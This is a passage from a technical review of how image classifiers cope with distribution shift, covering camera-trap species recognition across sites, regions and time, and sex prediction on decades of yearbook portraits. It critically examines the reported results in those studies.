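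Replacing the pretrained network helped much more than changing the training method. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2023) adapted CLIP to iWildCam by turning each label into a caption and training the model to match images with captions, as in its original training. Their largest model had a macro F1 of 59.9 at familiar cameras and 46.0 at new ones. Its score at new cameras was nearly as high as the ResNet-50's at familiar ones, but the gap between familiar and new cameras was still 13.9 points because scores at familiar cameras had risen too.

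Fine-tuning can also damage a pretrained model, since a network that adjusts to one set of cameras may lose features that would have been useful elsewhere. Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*, proposed a cheap remedy, which is to average the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

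At $\alpha = 0$ this is the original model, at $\alpha = 1$ the fine-tuned one, and at 0.5 every weight is halfway between the two. The points in between usually work because a fine-tuned network starts from the original and stays close to it, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would produce nonsense. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run. Wortsman and colleagues gained 4 to 6 points over earlier methods on variants of ImageNet, and 2 to 23 points on six other shifts, including iWildCam. The potential gain is smaller when the original model can hardly name the species.

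### From the Serengeti to the American Southwest

In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) studied a much larger geographic shift. They trained on 230,971 cropped animal images from Snapshot Serengeti in Tanzania, which covered 46 classes, and tested on the Terra Incognita photographs, which covered 16. They kept the two test sets from the 2018 experiment, but the cameras in both are new to a model trained on images from Africa.

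After training on the Serengeti images, CLIP with an adapter (a small set of trainable layers on top of the frozen model) correctly classified 84.8% of other Serengeti images and 16.2% of images from the nine cameras in the American "trans" test. The table compares it with models that had no Serengeti training and with others that did. Long-CLIP is a version of CLIP that accepts longer captions, BioCLIP is a version trained on images of plants, animals and fungi, and WildCLIP-LwF is CLIP fine-tuned on camera-trap images with a technique to limit forgetting.

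| Model | Trained on Serengeti images | Accuracy, ten "cis" cameras | Accuracy, nine "trans" cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| Long-CLIP | No | 42.4% | 37.6% |
| BioCLIP | No | 21.1% | 14.5% |
| CLIP with adapter | Yes | 27.5% | 16.2% |
| WildCLIP-LwF | Yes | 43.7% | 40.2% |
| WildIng | Yes | 50.1% | 40.0% |

The fall from 84.8% to 16.2% reflects new species as well as new scenery. Raccoons, opossums and coyotes don't live in the Serengeti, so the adapter had never trained on them. CLIP without the adapter got 34.7% of the same photographs right, so the extra training on African animals cut CLIP's accuracy on them by more than half.

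The three models without Serengeti training hadn't trained on either set of American cameras from the 2018 experiment, yet all three scored four to seven points lower on the nine trans cameras than on the ten cis cameras. The trans photographs are therefore probably somewhat harder in themselves, and if so, unfamiliar sites explain only part of the 2018 gap. We can't estimate the size of that part from these models' scores because they get most of the images wrong.

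WildIng tries to make recognition less dependent on scenery by adding text. The system has five steps:

1. MegaDetector, a general animal detector, finds the animal, and the system crops the photograph around it.
2. ChatGPT writes several short descriptions of each species. The text encoder of Long-CLIP turns each one into a list of numbers, and their average, $t_c$, represents species c.
3. The image encoder of Long-CLIP turns the crop into another list, $v$.
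4. LLaVA, a model that writes text about images, describes the animal in the crop. The text encoder and a small trainable network turn this description into a third list, $l$.
5. The score for each species is $\alpha\cos(v, t_c) + (1-\alpha)\cos(l, t_c)$ with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the species with the highest score is the prediction.

Only the small network in step 4 learns from the Serengeti images, so training takes about half an hour on one graphics processor. Using the system on another continent means replacing the list of species and their descriptions. A phrase such as "short tail and tufted ears" is meant to match a bobcat whatever the background.

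Santamaria and colleagues report that WildIng improves on BioCLIP, the weakest of the untrained models in their table, by 30%. The gain was 29 points on the cis cameras and 25 on the trans cameras. WildIng is built on Long-CLIP and beat it by 7.7 points on the cis cameras and 2.4 on the trans cameras. WildCLIP-LwF did marginally better than WildIng on the trans cameras. Santamaria and colleagues also tested the image encoder by itself with simple captions such as "a camera trap image of a bobcat". Without any Serengeti training, it scored 46.7% on the cis cameras and 37.2% on the trans cameras, within about three points of the full system.

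Other tests cast doubt on the explanation that text is the more stable signal. Replacing ChatGPT's descriptions with those from any of three other language models cut accuracy to 29% or 30% on the cis cameras and 20% to 23% on the trans cameras. This is well below the image encoder with simple captions, so the result depends heavily on the wording. LLaVA also writes its description from the same difficult photograph, so a change in the photographs can still mislead the system through the text. In one failure it described a horse when there was none in the picture, and for blurred images it produced vague or unrelated text.

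Training on photographs from the region had a far larger effect. Santamaria and colleagues trained the same systems on 12,313 images from the ten training cameras in the Southwest. WildIng then got 75.8% right on the nine trans cameras, and WildCLIP 84.5%, roughly twice the best score after training in Africa. WildCLIP scored 91.7% on the cis cameras. The 2018 classifier for cropped animals had scored about 92% and 80%, so the newer model was no better at old sites and about four points better at new ones. (The images are not exactly the same, because the 2018 crops came from hand-drawn boxes.)

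### Leaving out one region of Japan

Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026), in *SATOYAMACT*, studied the shift between regions within one country. The dataset is named after satoyama, the Japanese landscape of mixed farmland and woodland, where deer, boar and macaques damage crops. It has 12,642 cropped images of animals from three regions, Mie, Shizuoka and Wakayama, and about three-quarters of them are night-time infrared images. In the main test, a model is trained on two regions and then tested on identifying five common species in the third.

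| Model | Accuracy, Mie left out | Accuracy, Shizuoka left out | Accuracy, Wakayama left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP, frozen | 83.9% | 81.6% | 59.3% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 97.5% | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet network, fine-tuned | 88.4% | 95.7% | 72.5% |
| BioCLIP, fine-tuned | 86.1% | 93.4% | 62.8% |

All four models did worst in Wakayama, scoring 16 to 27 points below their average for the other two regions. Inoshita and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the data rather than to any particular model. The choice of model still mattered. In Wakayama, DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, was 21 points more accurate than frozen BioCLIP, even though BioCLIP specializes in living things.

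Differences in the mix of species probably explain part of the gap. The most common animals in the recordings are raccoon dogs in Mie, deer and macaques in Shizuoka, and deer and wild boar in Wakayama. A model trained without the Wakayama data has therefore probably seen few boar. In the examples Inoshita and colleagues show, the classifier labels boar, hares and raccoon dogs as deer with a confidence of 0.97 to 0.99. The recording format also differs, since Mie supplied photographs and the other two regions supplied video. Format can't explain the whole gap, because a model trained on Shizuoka video alone scored only 53.1% on Wakayama video, while one trained on Wakayama video alone scored 83.6% on Shizuoka video.

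The Wakayama images might also be harder regardless of the training data. Inoshita and colleagues helped separate this effect from the shift by training on all but one of the Wakayama camera positions and testing on the one left out. The fine-tuned ImageNet network scored between 78% and 98% at the seven positions, compared with 72.5% when trained on the other regions, so much of its drop in score came from having no local images. Frozen BioCLIP scored between 47% and 76%, above its earlier 59.3% at some positions and below it at others, so its features seem to suit these images poorly even with local training. The fine-tuned scores may be somewhat too high, because the positions are close together and neighboring cameras may have filmed the same animals.

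The domain generalization methods did no better here than on iWildCam. On frozen BioCLIP features, Group DRO reduced Wakayama's shortfall in macro F1 from 14.3 points to 8.5, but the score in Wakayama rose only from 37.1 to 37.5, while the score in Mie fell from 53.6 to 43.0. With full fine-tuning, Group DRO reached 71.0% accuracy in Wakayama, against 72.4% for standard training. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training, reached 72.8%, a gain within the variation between runs.

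Inoshita and colleagues recommend passing doubtful cases to people. When frozen BioCLIP labels only the half of the Wakayama images it is most confident about, its accuracy on them is still only 81.5%, and an expert has to look at the other half.

### A general detector and a regional classifier

Many camera-trap projects now use MegaDetector to find animals and a regional classifier to identify them, because detection transfers to new sites more easily than identification. MegaDetector draws boxes around animals, people and vehicles. Its developers trained it on millions of images from many projects. A project that combines the two models needs local labels only for the classifier.

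In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Paul Fergus of Liverpool John Moores University describes a British version of DeepFaune, a classifier built by a consortium of more than 50 French partners. He fine-tuned DeepFaune on 42,719 cropped images of animals in 28 British classes and tested it on photographs of 14 species from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project. Of the 21,640 test images, 1,039 were exact copies of images in his own archive, so he removed every sequence that contained a copy, which left 20,212 images. Some of these may still come from cameras that also supplied training images.

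Fergus scored each system in two ways. Strict scoring requires the exact species, while like-for-like scoring also accepts the broader groups that DeepFaune uses, such as "squirrel" for a grey squirrel. SpeciesNet, the third system in the table, is a global classifier with more than 2,000 labels that predicts a genus or family when its confidence in a species is low.

| System | Strict accuracy | Like-for-like accuracy |
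|---|---|---|
| British model, fine-tuned from an older DeepFaune | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| British model, fine-tuned from the newest DeepFaune | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Newest DeepFaune, unchanged | 56.5% | 91.4% |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% |

Under strict scoring, the regional models are much more accurate than DeepFaune, but mostly because they have labels that it lacks. DeepFaune has no label for a grey squirrel, for example, so it can't get one right. When broader names count as correct, the unchanged model is level with the regional ones or slightly ahead. On 1,850 images from contributors with no copied pictures in the archive, all three scored between 89.9% and 90.6%, and the differences were too small to be meaningful. Fine-tuning added the names that British conservationists need, but there is no sign that it made the model better at recognizing animals at new sites.

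The classifier needed few additional labels. With a tenth of the training crops, about 150 per class, its accuracy on the MammalWeb images was 88.7%, compared with 87.9% with all the crops. This resembles the 2018 finding that more photographs from the same sites hardly help, although here the classifier had already been trained on images from European camera traps. A training run on the smaller set took about 22 minutes on one graphics processor.

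Fergus reports a larger advantage for a regional model in Africa in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*. He trained a classifier for 33 sub-Saharan animals, paired it with MegaDetector, and tested it on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, three countries that had supplied no training data. It named the species correctly in 90.1% of images, compared with 53.0% for SpeciesNet. SpeciesNet gave a species name for only 57% of the images, but it was usually right when it did. Fergus also used the same regional data to train two models that find and name animals in a single pass. They scored about 55% and missed the animal in about a quarter of the images. The two-stage system probably did better largely because it separates finding animals from naming them, although it also had a newer classifier.

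In the British test, the two-stage design left the detector's errors uncorrected. MegaDetector found boxes in 848 of the 2,857 pictures labelled empty, and the classifier then named an animal in each of the 848. A few of those pictures did contain an animal that the human labels had missed, but most of the boxes were on background. Switching to the newest DeepFaune changed some of the names but removed none of these errors, because the classifier had no "empty" label for rejecting a bad box. The detector also missed the animals in 95 pictures, which no classifier can correct, even though some of the animals were clearly visible.

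Cropping doesn't remove differences in lighting, camera angle or the mix of species. The first British model labelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer, a species in its training data but not in the test images. The model built on the newest DeepFaune made the same mistake 126 times. MegaDetector also makes new sites harder to study, because its training images are not public. Koh and colleagues left it out of their iWildCam baselines partly because this prevented them from running controlled experiments with it.

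Rare species remain the hardest to assess. Fergus says a main reason for building a British model is to tell native red squirrels from invasive grey ones. But the test contained only three pictures of red squirrels, all from one sequence, and both British models labelled all three as grey.

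## One camera trap over months and years

Many ecologists leave a camera in the same place for years and want a model that keeps working there, but the photographs change as vegetation grows, the weather varies and animals migrate. In the 2018 Terra Incognita experiment, Beery and colleagues avoided this problem by alternating training and test days, so that both covered the same seasons. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied it directly in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*. Their benchmark, StreamTrap, trains a model on a camera's past photographs and tests whether it can identify the animals in later ones.

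### How StreamTrap works

Jeon and colleagues took 17 collections of photographs from LILA BC and divided each camera's record into 30-day intervals, merging any interval with fewer than 200 images into a neighbouring one. They split each interval into training and test images, keeping all the frames of a burst on the same side. They trained the model on the labelled training images from every interval so far and tested it on the next interval. That interval's labels then became available, and the cycle repeated.

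The test part of each interval has the same number of images of every species. An interval's score is its average accuracy across species, and a camera's score is the average of its interval scores.

StreamTrap has about 3.3 million images from 546 cameras. 188 of the cameras are in the Serengeti and 139 belong to a single New Zealand collection, so totals over all the cameras depend heavily on those two places. The records run from six months to a few years, which is too short to show drift over decades.

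Several choices make the task easier than real use. Jeon and colleagues kept only cameras with more than 1,000 usable images over at least six months, and only images in which MegaDetector found an animal with a confidence above 0.8. These filters removed 89% of the cameras and 80% of the images. MegaDetector had also trained on at least three of the 17 collections, so it probably finds animals more reliably here than at a new camera. The benchmark also assumes that somebody labels the images from each interval before the next one begins. Biologists in the American Southwest labeled three images a minute, and at that rate 200 images from one camera take more than an hour.

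Two further choices have a larger effect. The model picks only from the species known to occur at the camera, and each interval's test leaves out species with fewer than ten images in that interval. Jeon and colleagues relaxed these restrictions one at a time at ten randomly chosen cameras. A model with no local training scored 82.5% under the normal rules, 73.1% when the rare species were included, and 37.8% when it had to choose among all 1,096 labels in the benchmark.

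### BioCLIP 2 without local training

That model was BioCLIP 2, a successor to the BioCLIP model in the previous section. In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) further trained a CLIP model on 214 million images of living things, each paired with the organism's common name, scientific name or place in the tree of life. Used zero-shot, BioCLIP 2 averaged 84.3% over all the StreamTrap cameras, compared with 72.3% for CLIP.

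The average doesn't show how much accuracy varied between sites. With every species counted equally, BioCLIP 2 scored above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others. An ecologist with a camera in the first group might use the model as it is. In the second group, its average error rate across species would be at least 20%.

BioCLIP 2 did much worse in Gu and colleagues' own tests on camera-trap photographs, averaging 53.9% over five collections. Longer species lists probably explain much of the difference. BioCLIP 2 scored 47.9% on the collection from Orinoquía in Colombia. Random guessing on that collection gives 3.6%, which implies about 28 candidate species, while the six Orinoquía cameras in StreamTrap have only 7 to 11 species each. StreamTrap's filters also remove many of the hardest pictures.

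BioCLIP 2 may have trained on some of the photographs in StreamTrap, which could make some of the StreamTrap scores too high. Its training set includes about 618,000 camera-trap images from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a database of species records. Gu and colleagues used digital fingerprints to remove exact and near copies of their own test images from the training set. But only one of their five camera-trap test collections, Orinoquía, is also in StreamTrap, so this precaution doesn't cover StreamTrap's other 16 collections. Jeon and colleagues don't report a check of their own. If there is overlap, local training is probably more useful than these comparisons suggest at a camera whose photographs weren't in the training set.

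### Why training on past images made the model worse

Jeon and colleagues next fine-tuned BioCLIP 2 at 20 cameras, chosen to cover a wide range of zero-shot scores. They updated all the weights, used the standard loss, and trained on everything labelled so far. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% with no local training to 53.2%. Accuracy dropped at all 20 cameras, by 0.4 to 54.6 points.

Five of the 20 scores are exactly 25.0%, 33.3% or 50.0%. A model that gives every picture the same label gets those scores when a test has four, three or two species, so at some cameras the network may have stopped telling species apart. The size of the average loss is uncertain. On their project page, Jeon and colleagues give averages of 81.9% and 67.9%, a fall of 14 points instead of 22.6. These averages are also for 20 representative cameras, and the page doesn't explain the difference.

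One cause is that the training data are scarce and unbalanced, because a camera photographs whatever walks past. At the average StreamTrap camera, the two most common species account for about 71% of the images, while the two least common have about 49 images between them. The standard loss rewards a network for predicting common species when a picture is unclear. Each training step can also lower the score of a species that hasn't appeared yet, even though BioCLIP 2 recognised it before.

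StreamTrap's balanced tests penalize this bias especially heavily. A model that labels every dark blur a coyote is usually right at a camera that records mostly coyotes, but coyotes are no more common than any other species in a StreamTrap test, so the same bias lowers the score. Plain fine-tuning would probably look less harmful if measured by ordinary accuracy.

To measure how much of the problem remained without change over time, Jeon and colleagues trained a model for each camera on the training images from all its intervals and tested it on held-out images from the same intervals. Each model was therefore trained on images from every season in its test. These models still did worse than zero-shot BioCLIP 2 at 214 of the 546 cameras. Scarce and unbalanced data are the more likely cause of those losses, since change between the training months and the test months can't explain them.

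### Measuring how the mix of species changes

The other cause is change over time, in both the scenery and the animals. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the changing scenery with photographs, and they measure the changing mix of species with a quantity they call Temporal Class Distribution Shift (TCDS). Let $s_{c,j}$ be the share of images in interval j that show species c. The change from one interval to the next is the sum, over all species, of how far that share moved:

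$$D_j = \sum_c \left|s_{c,j} - s_{c,j-1}\right|.$$

With n intervals there are n − 1 such changes, and the TCDS is their average, $(D_2 + D_3 + \dots + D_n)/(n-1)$.

Suppose a camera records only coyotes and bobcats over three intervals.

| Interval | Coyotes | Bobcats | Change from the previous interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |

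The TCDS is (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.7. The measure is 0 if the mix never changes and 2 if each interval has entirely different species from the one before. Half the TCDS is the average share of pictures that would have to switch species to turn one interval's mix into the next, which is 35% here. Jeon and colleagues report a TCDS of 0.77 for one real camera and 0.12 for another.

TCDS compares only neighbouring intervals, so it can miss slow change. If the share of coyotes fell from 90% to 10% in eight equal steps, the TCDS would be only 0.2, although the mix of species had almost reversed. It also doesn't measure changes in the background. Because the tests are balanced, a shift in the mix lowers the model's score mainly when it brings in species that the model has rarely or never trained on.

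### A loss that corrects for frequency, and smaller updates

Jeon and colleagues found a repair with two parts. The first is balanced softmax, a loss that takes account of how common each species is in the training data. If $\eta_c(x)$ is the network's score for species c on image x, and $n_c$ is the number of training images of that species, the loss for an image of species y is

$$-\log\frac{n_y\, e^{\eta_y(x)}}{\sum_c n_c\, e^{\eta_c(x)}}.$$

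Suppose the training set has 900 coyotes and 100 bobcats, and the two are equally likely to appear as a dark blur. Nine in ten blurs are then coyotes. With the standard loss, the network learns to score a blur as nine times as likely to be a coyote as a bobcat. With balanced softmax, the counts 900 and 100 already supply that ratio during training, so the network learns to give both animals the same score. The counts are not used at test time, so the network treats the two animals as equally likely.

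The second part is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits how far fine-tuning can change the network. For a weight matrix W, the original weights stay fixed, only two thin matrices, B and A, are trained, and the network uses W + BA. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has about a million entries. With the rank of 8 that Jeon and colleagues used, B and A together have 16,384, or 1.6% as many.

They compared the two parts at 20 cameras, training on images from all the intervals.

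| Loss | Weights updated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | All | 85.9% |
| Balanced softmax | All | 85.1% |
| Standard | LoRA only | 86.0% |
| Balanced softmax | LoRA only | 90.3% |

Jeon and colleagues write that each part helped marginally by itself, but in their table balanced softmax alone scores slightly below the standard loss. Only the combination clearly helped. This may be because a network whose weights can all change can memorise the few pictures of a rare species, whichever loss is used.

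Trained on images from all the intervals, the repaired model beat zero-shot BioCLIP 2 at 474 of the 546 cameras, compared with 332 for plain fine-tuning. (The project page gives the 474 figure for a model trained only on past intervals, but the paper gives it for the all-interval model.) Jeon and colleagues found that the training and test images differed sharply at the six cameras where the repaired model lost by more than ten points. For example, one set was taken mostly during the day and the other mostly at night.

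The test in which the model is trained only on past images is more useful to an ecologist. For the 20 cameras in the earlier comparison, the repaired model averaged 82.2%, 6.4 points above zero-shot. The next table splits these cameras by how well BioCLIP 2 did without local training.

| Cameras | Zero-shot | Plain fine-tuning, past intervals | Repaired, past intervals | Repaired, all intervals |
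|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with zero-shot above 73% | 84.0% | 54.9% | 83.9% | 90.8% |
| 8 with zero-shot of about 70% or less | 63.6% | 50.7% | 79.7% | 89.9% |
| All 20 | 75.8% | 53.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% |

The repaired model did worse than zero-shot at 5 of the 20 cameras, by 1.0 to 6.7 points, although Jeon and colleagues write that it "consistently outperforms" zero-shot. All five are in the first group, where gains and losses cancel out. The overall average improvement comes entirely from the eight cameras where BioCLIP 2 had struggled. The average gain at those cameras was 16 points.

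The benefit also depends on the species list. At the ten cameras where Jeon and colleagues relaxed their assumptions, the repaired model trained on past intervals scored 83.7%, about one point above zero-shot. When both chose among all 1,096 labels, it scored 76.7% and zero-shot scored 37.8%. The model had evidently learned from local training which animals to expect, information that an ecologist's good species list could have supplied without any training.

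The pattern reversed when the test included rare species. The model trained on past intervals scored 73.4%, level with zero-shot, while the all-interval model scored only 66.8%. Jeon and colleagues suspect that training on all the data at once fits the model too closely to the common animals. They use the all-interval model as an upper bound on what local training could achieve, but it isn't an upper bound for rare species, which ecologists often most want to find.

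### How much of the remaining gap is change over time

At the 20 cameras, the repaired model scored 8.2 points lower when it trained on past intervals than when it trained on all of them. Jeon and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to change between intervals. But the all-interval model also had more training images, especially compared with a model trained on only the first month or two. To avoid this problem, Koh and colleagues kept the number of training images equal in the mixed-to-test comparison described earlier. Without this control, 8.2 points is probably an overestimate of how much change over time lowers the score.

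Jeon and colleagues tried three ways to close the gap at 50 more cameras. In each case they used the labels of the future test images to choose the best setting.

| Addition to the repaired model | Accuracy | What the future labels decided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | |
| Raising the scores of absent or scarce species | 83.7% | How much to raise them |
| Averaging the weights with those of the original model | 83.2% | The proportions of the average |
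| Going back to an earlier version of the model | 86.1% | Which version to use |
| Training on all intervals instead | 87.0% | |

The result for earlier versions fits a seasonal explanation, in which a model from last spring may suit this spring better than one just trained on winter images. But an ecologist using the camera couldn't choose a version by its score on the test images, and the highest of several scores on the same images is partly due to luck. Jeon and colleagues present all three gains as upper limits and don't report how much would remain if an ecologist had to choose the settings from past data.

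### Deciding when to retrain

Jeon and colleagues tested whether an ecologist could use BioCLIP 2's own confidence to judge, before labelling any images, whether the model is accurate enough for a new camera. They took the highest probability the model gave to any species in each image, averaged it for each camera, and compared that average with the model's accuracy there. In the paper they call the correlation moderate and note that many cameras don't follow it. On the project page they call it weak but give a correlation of 0.907, which would be strong, so either the figure or the description must be wrong. Cameras with short species lists may also raise the correlation, because a shorter list tends to make the model both more confident and more accurate.

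The next decision is whether to stop updating a model after a while. At eight cameras with more than a year of data, Jeon and colleagues stopped training at different points and tested the model on later intervals. Accuracy was 76.2% with no local training, 73.1% when training stopped after a quarter of the intervals, 77.8% after half, 82.7% after three-quarters and 84.9% with updates throughout. Stopping after a quarter was therefore slightly worse than not training locally at all. These figures are only a rough guide, because models that stopped training later were tested on fewer and different months. *Continually Adapt or Not (CAN)?*, an earlier paper that also used 546 cameras from 17 LILA BC collections, likewise found that updates were generally necessary but might become less so over time.

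Jeon and colleagues also looked for a rule to decide, at each interval, whether to label the new images and retrain or to keep the current model. They collected cases from 80 cameras, and in half of the cases retraining raised accuracy on the following interval. One rule called for retraining when the model's confidence on the new images was low. The other called for it when the CLIP features of the new images were far from those of the earlier ones. Both rules made the right choice only 47% to 48% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

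The choice between retraining and keeping the existing model seemed to matter a great deal. When skipping retraining was right, the existing model scored 86.2% and the retrained one 65.3%. When retraining was right, the retrained model scored 89.6% and the existing one 64.6%. Following the confidence rule gave an average of 75.9%, compared with 77.4% for choosing at random and 87.8% for always choosing correctly.

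Some of these swings of more than 20 points may be noise. If the species with the fewest images in an interval has ten, and some of those are used for training, a balanced test set has fewer than ten images of each species. With five images per species, a single mistake changes that species' accuracy by 20 points. Jeon and colleagues sorted the cases by which model scored higher on such a test, so in some cases the "right" choice may have been due to chance, which no rule could have predicted.

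## School portraits across the decades

The camera-trap records in StreamTrap cover a few years at most, but school yearbooks go back more than a century and contain much the same kind of picture every year, a student facing the camera. Shiry Ginosar and colleagues collected 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors, taken between 1905 and 2013 at 128 schools in 27 states. Researchers who use this collection, called Yearbook, usually shrink each portrait to 32 by 32 pixels and train a model to predict the student's recorded sex.

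Hairstyles, clothing, glasses, photographic style and the habit of smiling for the camera all changed over the century. The two classes stay roughly balanced, so there is little label shift and random guessing scores about 50%. The change is mainly covariate shift, but Holzinger and Colletti think there is concept shift too. At 32 pixels, a portrait may show little more than the outline of the hair. If an outline almost always belonged to girls in one decade and to both sexes in another, the most probable label for the same blurry image would change.

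In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) warn that a task with only two labels excludes nonbinary people, may misgender transgender people and may reinforce harmful gender norms. A high score also doesn't prove that a model can tell sex from a face, because the model may have learned how boys and girls of a certain period wore their hair.

### Training up to 1970

Wild-Time is a benchmark for change over time that includes Yearbook, a set of satellite images, and three collections of text and medical records. For Yearbook, Yao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on portraits from 1930 to 1970 and tested it on those from 1971 to 2013. (The paper's image counts imply that the portraits from 1970 are in both sets, where they would make up about 4% of the test images.)

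Models trained the standard way scored 98.0% on held-out portraits from the training years and 79.5% on later ones, so the error rate rose about tenfold. In the worst year, accuracy was 63.1%. The decline wasn't steady, since models did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986.

Yao and colleagues tried a range of dividing years and kept the one with the largest gap. The fall of 18.5 points is therefore close to the worst for a single split of this collection, and a typical split would give a smaller fall.

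To check whether the later portraits were simply harder, the researchers trained a network on all the years together. It scored 94.6% on the later portraits, which suggests that most of the fall came from the shift. But that score may be too high, because the test set contains every later portrait and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers removed the ones the network had trained on.

### Continual learning, domain generalisation and adaptation without labels

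Yao and colleagues compared standard training with 12 other methods. Four of them were continual-learning methods, which train on the years in order, so the network sees the portraits closest in time to the test last. The simplest fine-tunes the network on each new year. EWC adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier years, and A-GEM stores a sample of old portraits and avoids updates that would raise the error on them.

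A gradual change has no natural boundaries between sources, so the researchers treated overlapping five-year windows as separate sources for CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. Two other methods, LISA and SWA, ignore the year. LISA trains on blends of two portraits with the same label, and SWA averages weights during training, much as SWAD did in the Japanese study.

| Method | Average accuracy, later years | Standard deviation | Accuracy, worst year |
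|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.5% | 6.2 | 63.1% |
| Fine-tuning year by year | 82.0% | 1.5 | 69.6% |
| EWC | 80.1% | 0.2 | 66.6% |
| A-GEM | 81.0% | 1.4 | 67.1% |
| CORAL | 77.5% | 2.2 | 59.3% |
| IRM | 80.5% | 3.5 | 64.4% |
| Group DRO | 77.1% | 1.7 | 61.0% |
| LISA | 83.7% | 4.6 | 68.5% |
| SWA | 84.3% | 3.1 | 67.9% |

SWA had the highest average, 4.8 points above standard training. With three runs per method and a standard deviation of 6.2 points for standard training, that lead could easily be due to chance. Even if the lead is real, it closes only about a quarter of the gap. The methods that use source labels did no better here than on camera traps.

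Another approach is to adjust the model to the new portraits once they arrive, without labels. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024) did this on nearly the same split in *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*. Their method, STAD, changes only the network's final layer. This layer holds a prototype for each class, which is a list of numbers that the features of a typical member should match. STAD groups the features of each new batch of portraits into two clusters and moves each prototype towards its cluster. A statistical model of how prototypes drift from one step to the next keeps the new prototypes close to the old ones.

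STAD raised average accuracy from 81.3% to 86.2%, with gains of about ten points in some years of the 1980s. Without the link to earlier prototypes, its accuracy was 57.8%. A much simpler method achieved most of the gain, reaching 84.5% by recomputing the averages a network uses to rescale its features.

The simpler method depends on a mixed stream of portraits, however. When Schirmer and colleagues sorted the portraits by sex, its score fell to 70.5%, well below that of the unadapted model. If a batch contains only girls, its average reflects their sex as well as the fashion of the year, so rescaling by that average removes some of the difference the classifier uses. STAD still scored 84.7% on the sorted portraits.

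### The drift matrix

A single split gives a result for only one dividing year. Holzinger and Colletti instead trained a new model for each of 104 years, using all the portraits up to that year, and tested every model on every year. They arranged the scores in a drift matrix M, where $M_{ij}$ is the accuracy on period j of the model trained through period i. Here is an invented example with three periods.

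| Trained through | Tested on 1950s | Tested on 1960s | Tested on 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 96% | 88% | 71% |
| 1960s | 95% | 94% | 81% |
| 1970s | 95% | 93% | 92% |

Three numbers summarise the matrix:

- The in-distribution score is the average of the diagonal, where a model meets new portraits from the last period in its training data. Here it is (96 + 94 + 92) / 3 = 94%.
- The future score is the average of the entries with j > i, where the test period comes after the training data. Here it is (88 + 71 + 81) / 3 = 80%.
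- The decay is the first minus the second, or 14 points.

The remaining entries show whether a model still works on older periods, and none of the three summaries uses them.

With 104 years, the future score gives heavy weight to models that had little training data. A model trained through the first year is tested on 103 later years, while one trained through the second-to-last year is tested on only one. Models whose training stops in the first half of the timeline account for three-quarters of the future entries but only half of the diagonal. The decay therefore reflects small early training sets as well as the passage of time.

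### Whether the most accurate models are the least robust

Holzinger and Colletti compared 21 models. They trained 12 from scratch, using four designs in three sizes each. The first design, a fully connected network, treats the image as a flat list of pixels. The second, a convolutional network, detects small local patterns wherever they occur, and the third, a residual network, is a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers. The fourth, a vision transformer, cuts the image into patches and learns how to relate them. The other nine models were frozen pretrained networks with a linear classifier on top.

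The table shows five of the models. The last column gives each model's decay as a share of its initial lead over guessing (its in-distribution score minus 50).

| Model | In-distribution | Future | Decay in points | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.8% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Small fully connected network | 69.3% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| ConvNeXt, frozen | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
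| CLIP, frozen | 73.2% | 64.1% | 9.1 | 39% |
| DINOv3, frozen | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model accurate in its own period are the first to lose their meaning, so the most accurate models degrade fastest. The decay in points fits this. The two best convolutional networks lost about 14 points, the frozen networks lost 7.9 to 10.4, and the small fully connected network lost 7.1. (The paper calls 62.3% the small network's starting accuracy, but its own results table lists that figure as the future score. Adding the decay gives a starting accuracy of about 69.3%.)

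But the small network started at 69.3% accuracy, only 19.3 points above chance. It lost 37% of that lead, while the large convolutional network lost 32% of its lead and DINOv3 lost half. Measured by relative increase in error, the small network did better than the large convolutional network. Its error rose by about a quarter, while the large network's nearly tripled. Whether more accurate models are less robust therefore depends on the measure used.

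When choosing a model, the future score matters more than any of these measures, and the convolutional network's is still 17 points higher than the small fully connected network's. All six convolutional and residual networks also had higher future scores than every frozen network and every model of the other two designs. Holzinger and Colletti recommend considering how long a model will be used before retraining, but on these averages that wouldn't change the choice.

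They also plotted accuracy against the number of years between training and testing. The curves for different designs converge as the interval grows, then cross, and end near 50%. But the longest intervals are possible only for models trained on the earliest years. When trained on 1905 alone, each of the 21 models averaged between 45% and 51% on later years, probably because it had seen so few portraits. The results at the longest intervals are therefore poor evidence that an accurate model loses its advantage as it ages.

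The results for particular training years also make the overall pattern less clear. The next table gives averages for each design. A negative loss means the models did better on later years than on the last training year.

| Design | Future score, trained to 1944 | Loss | Future score, trained to 1978 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
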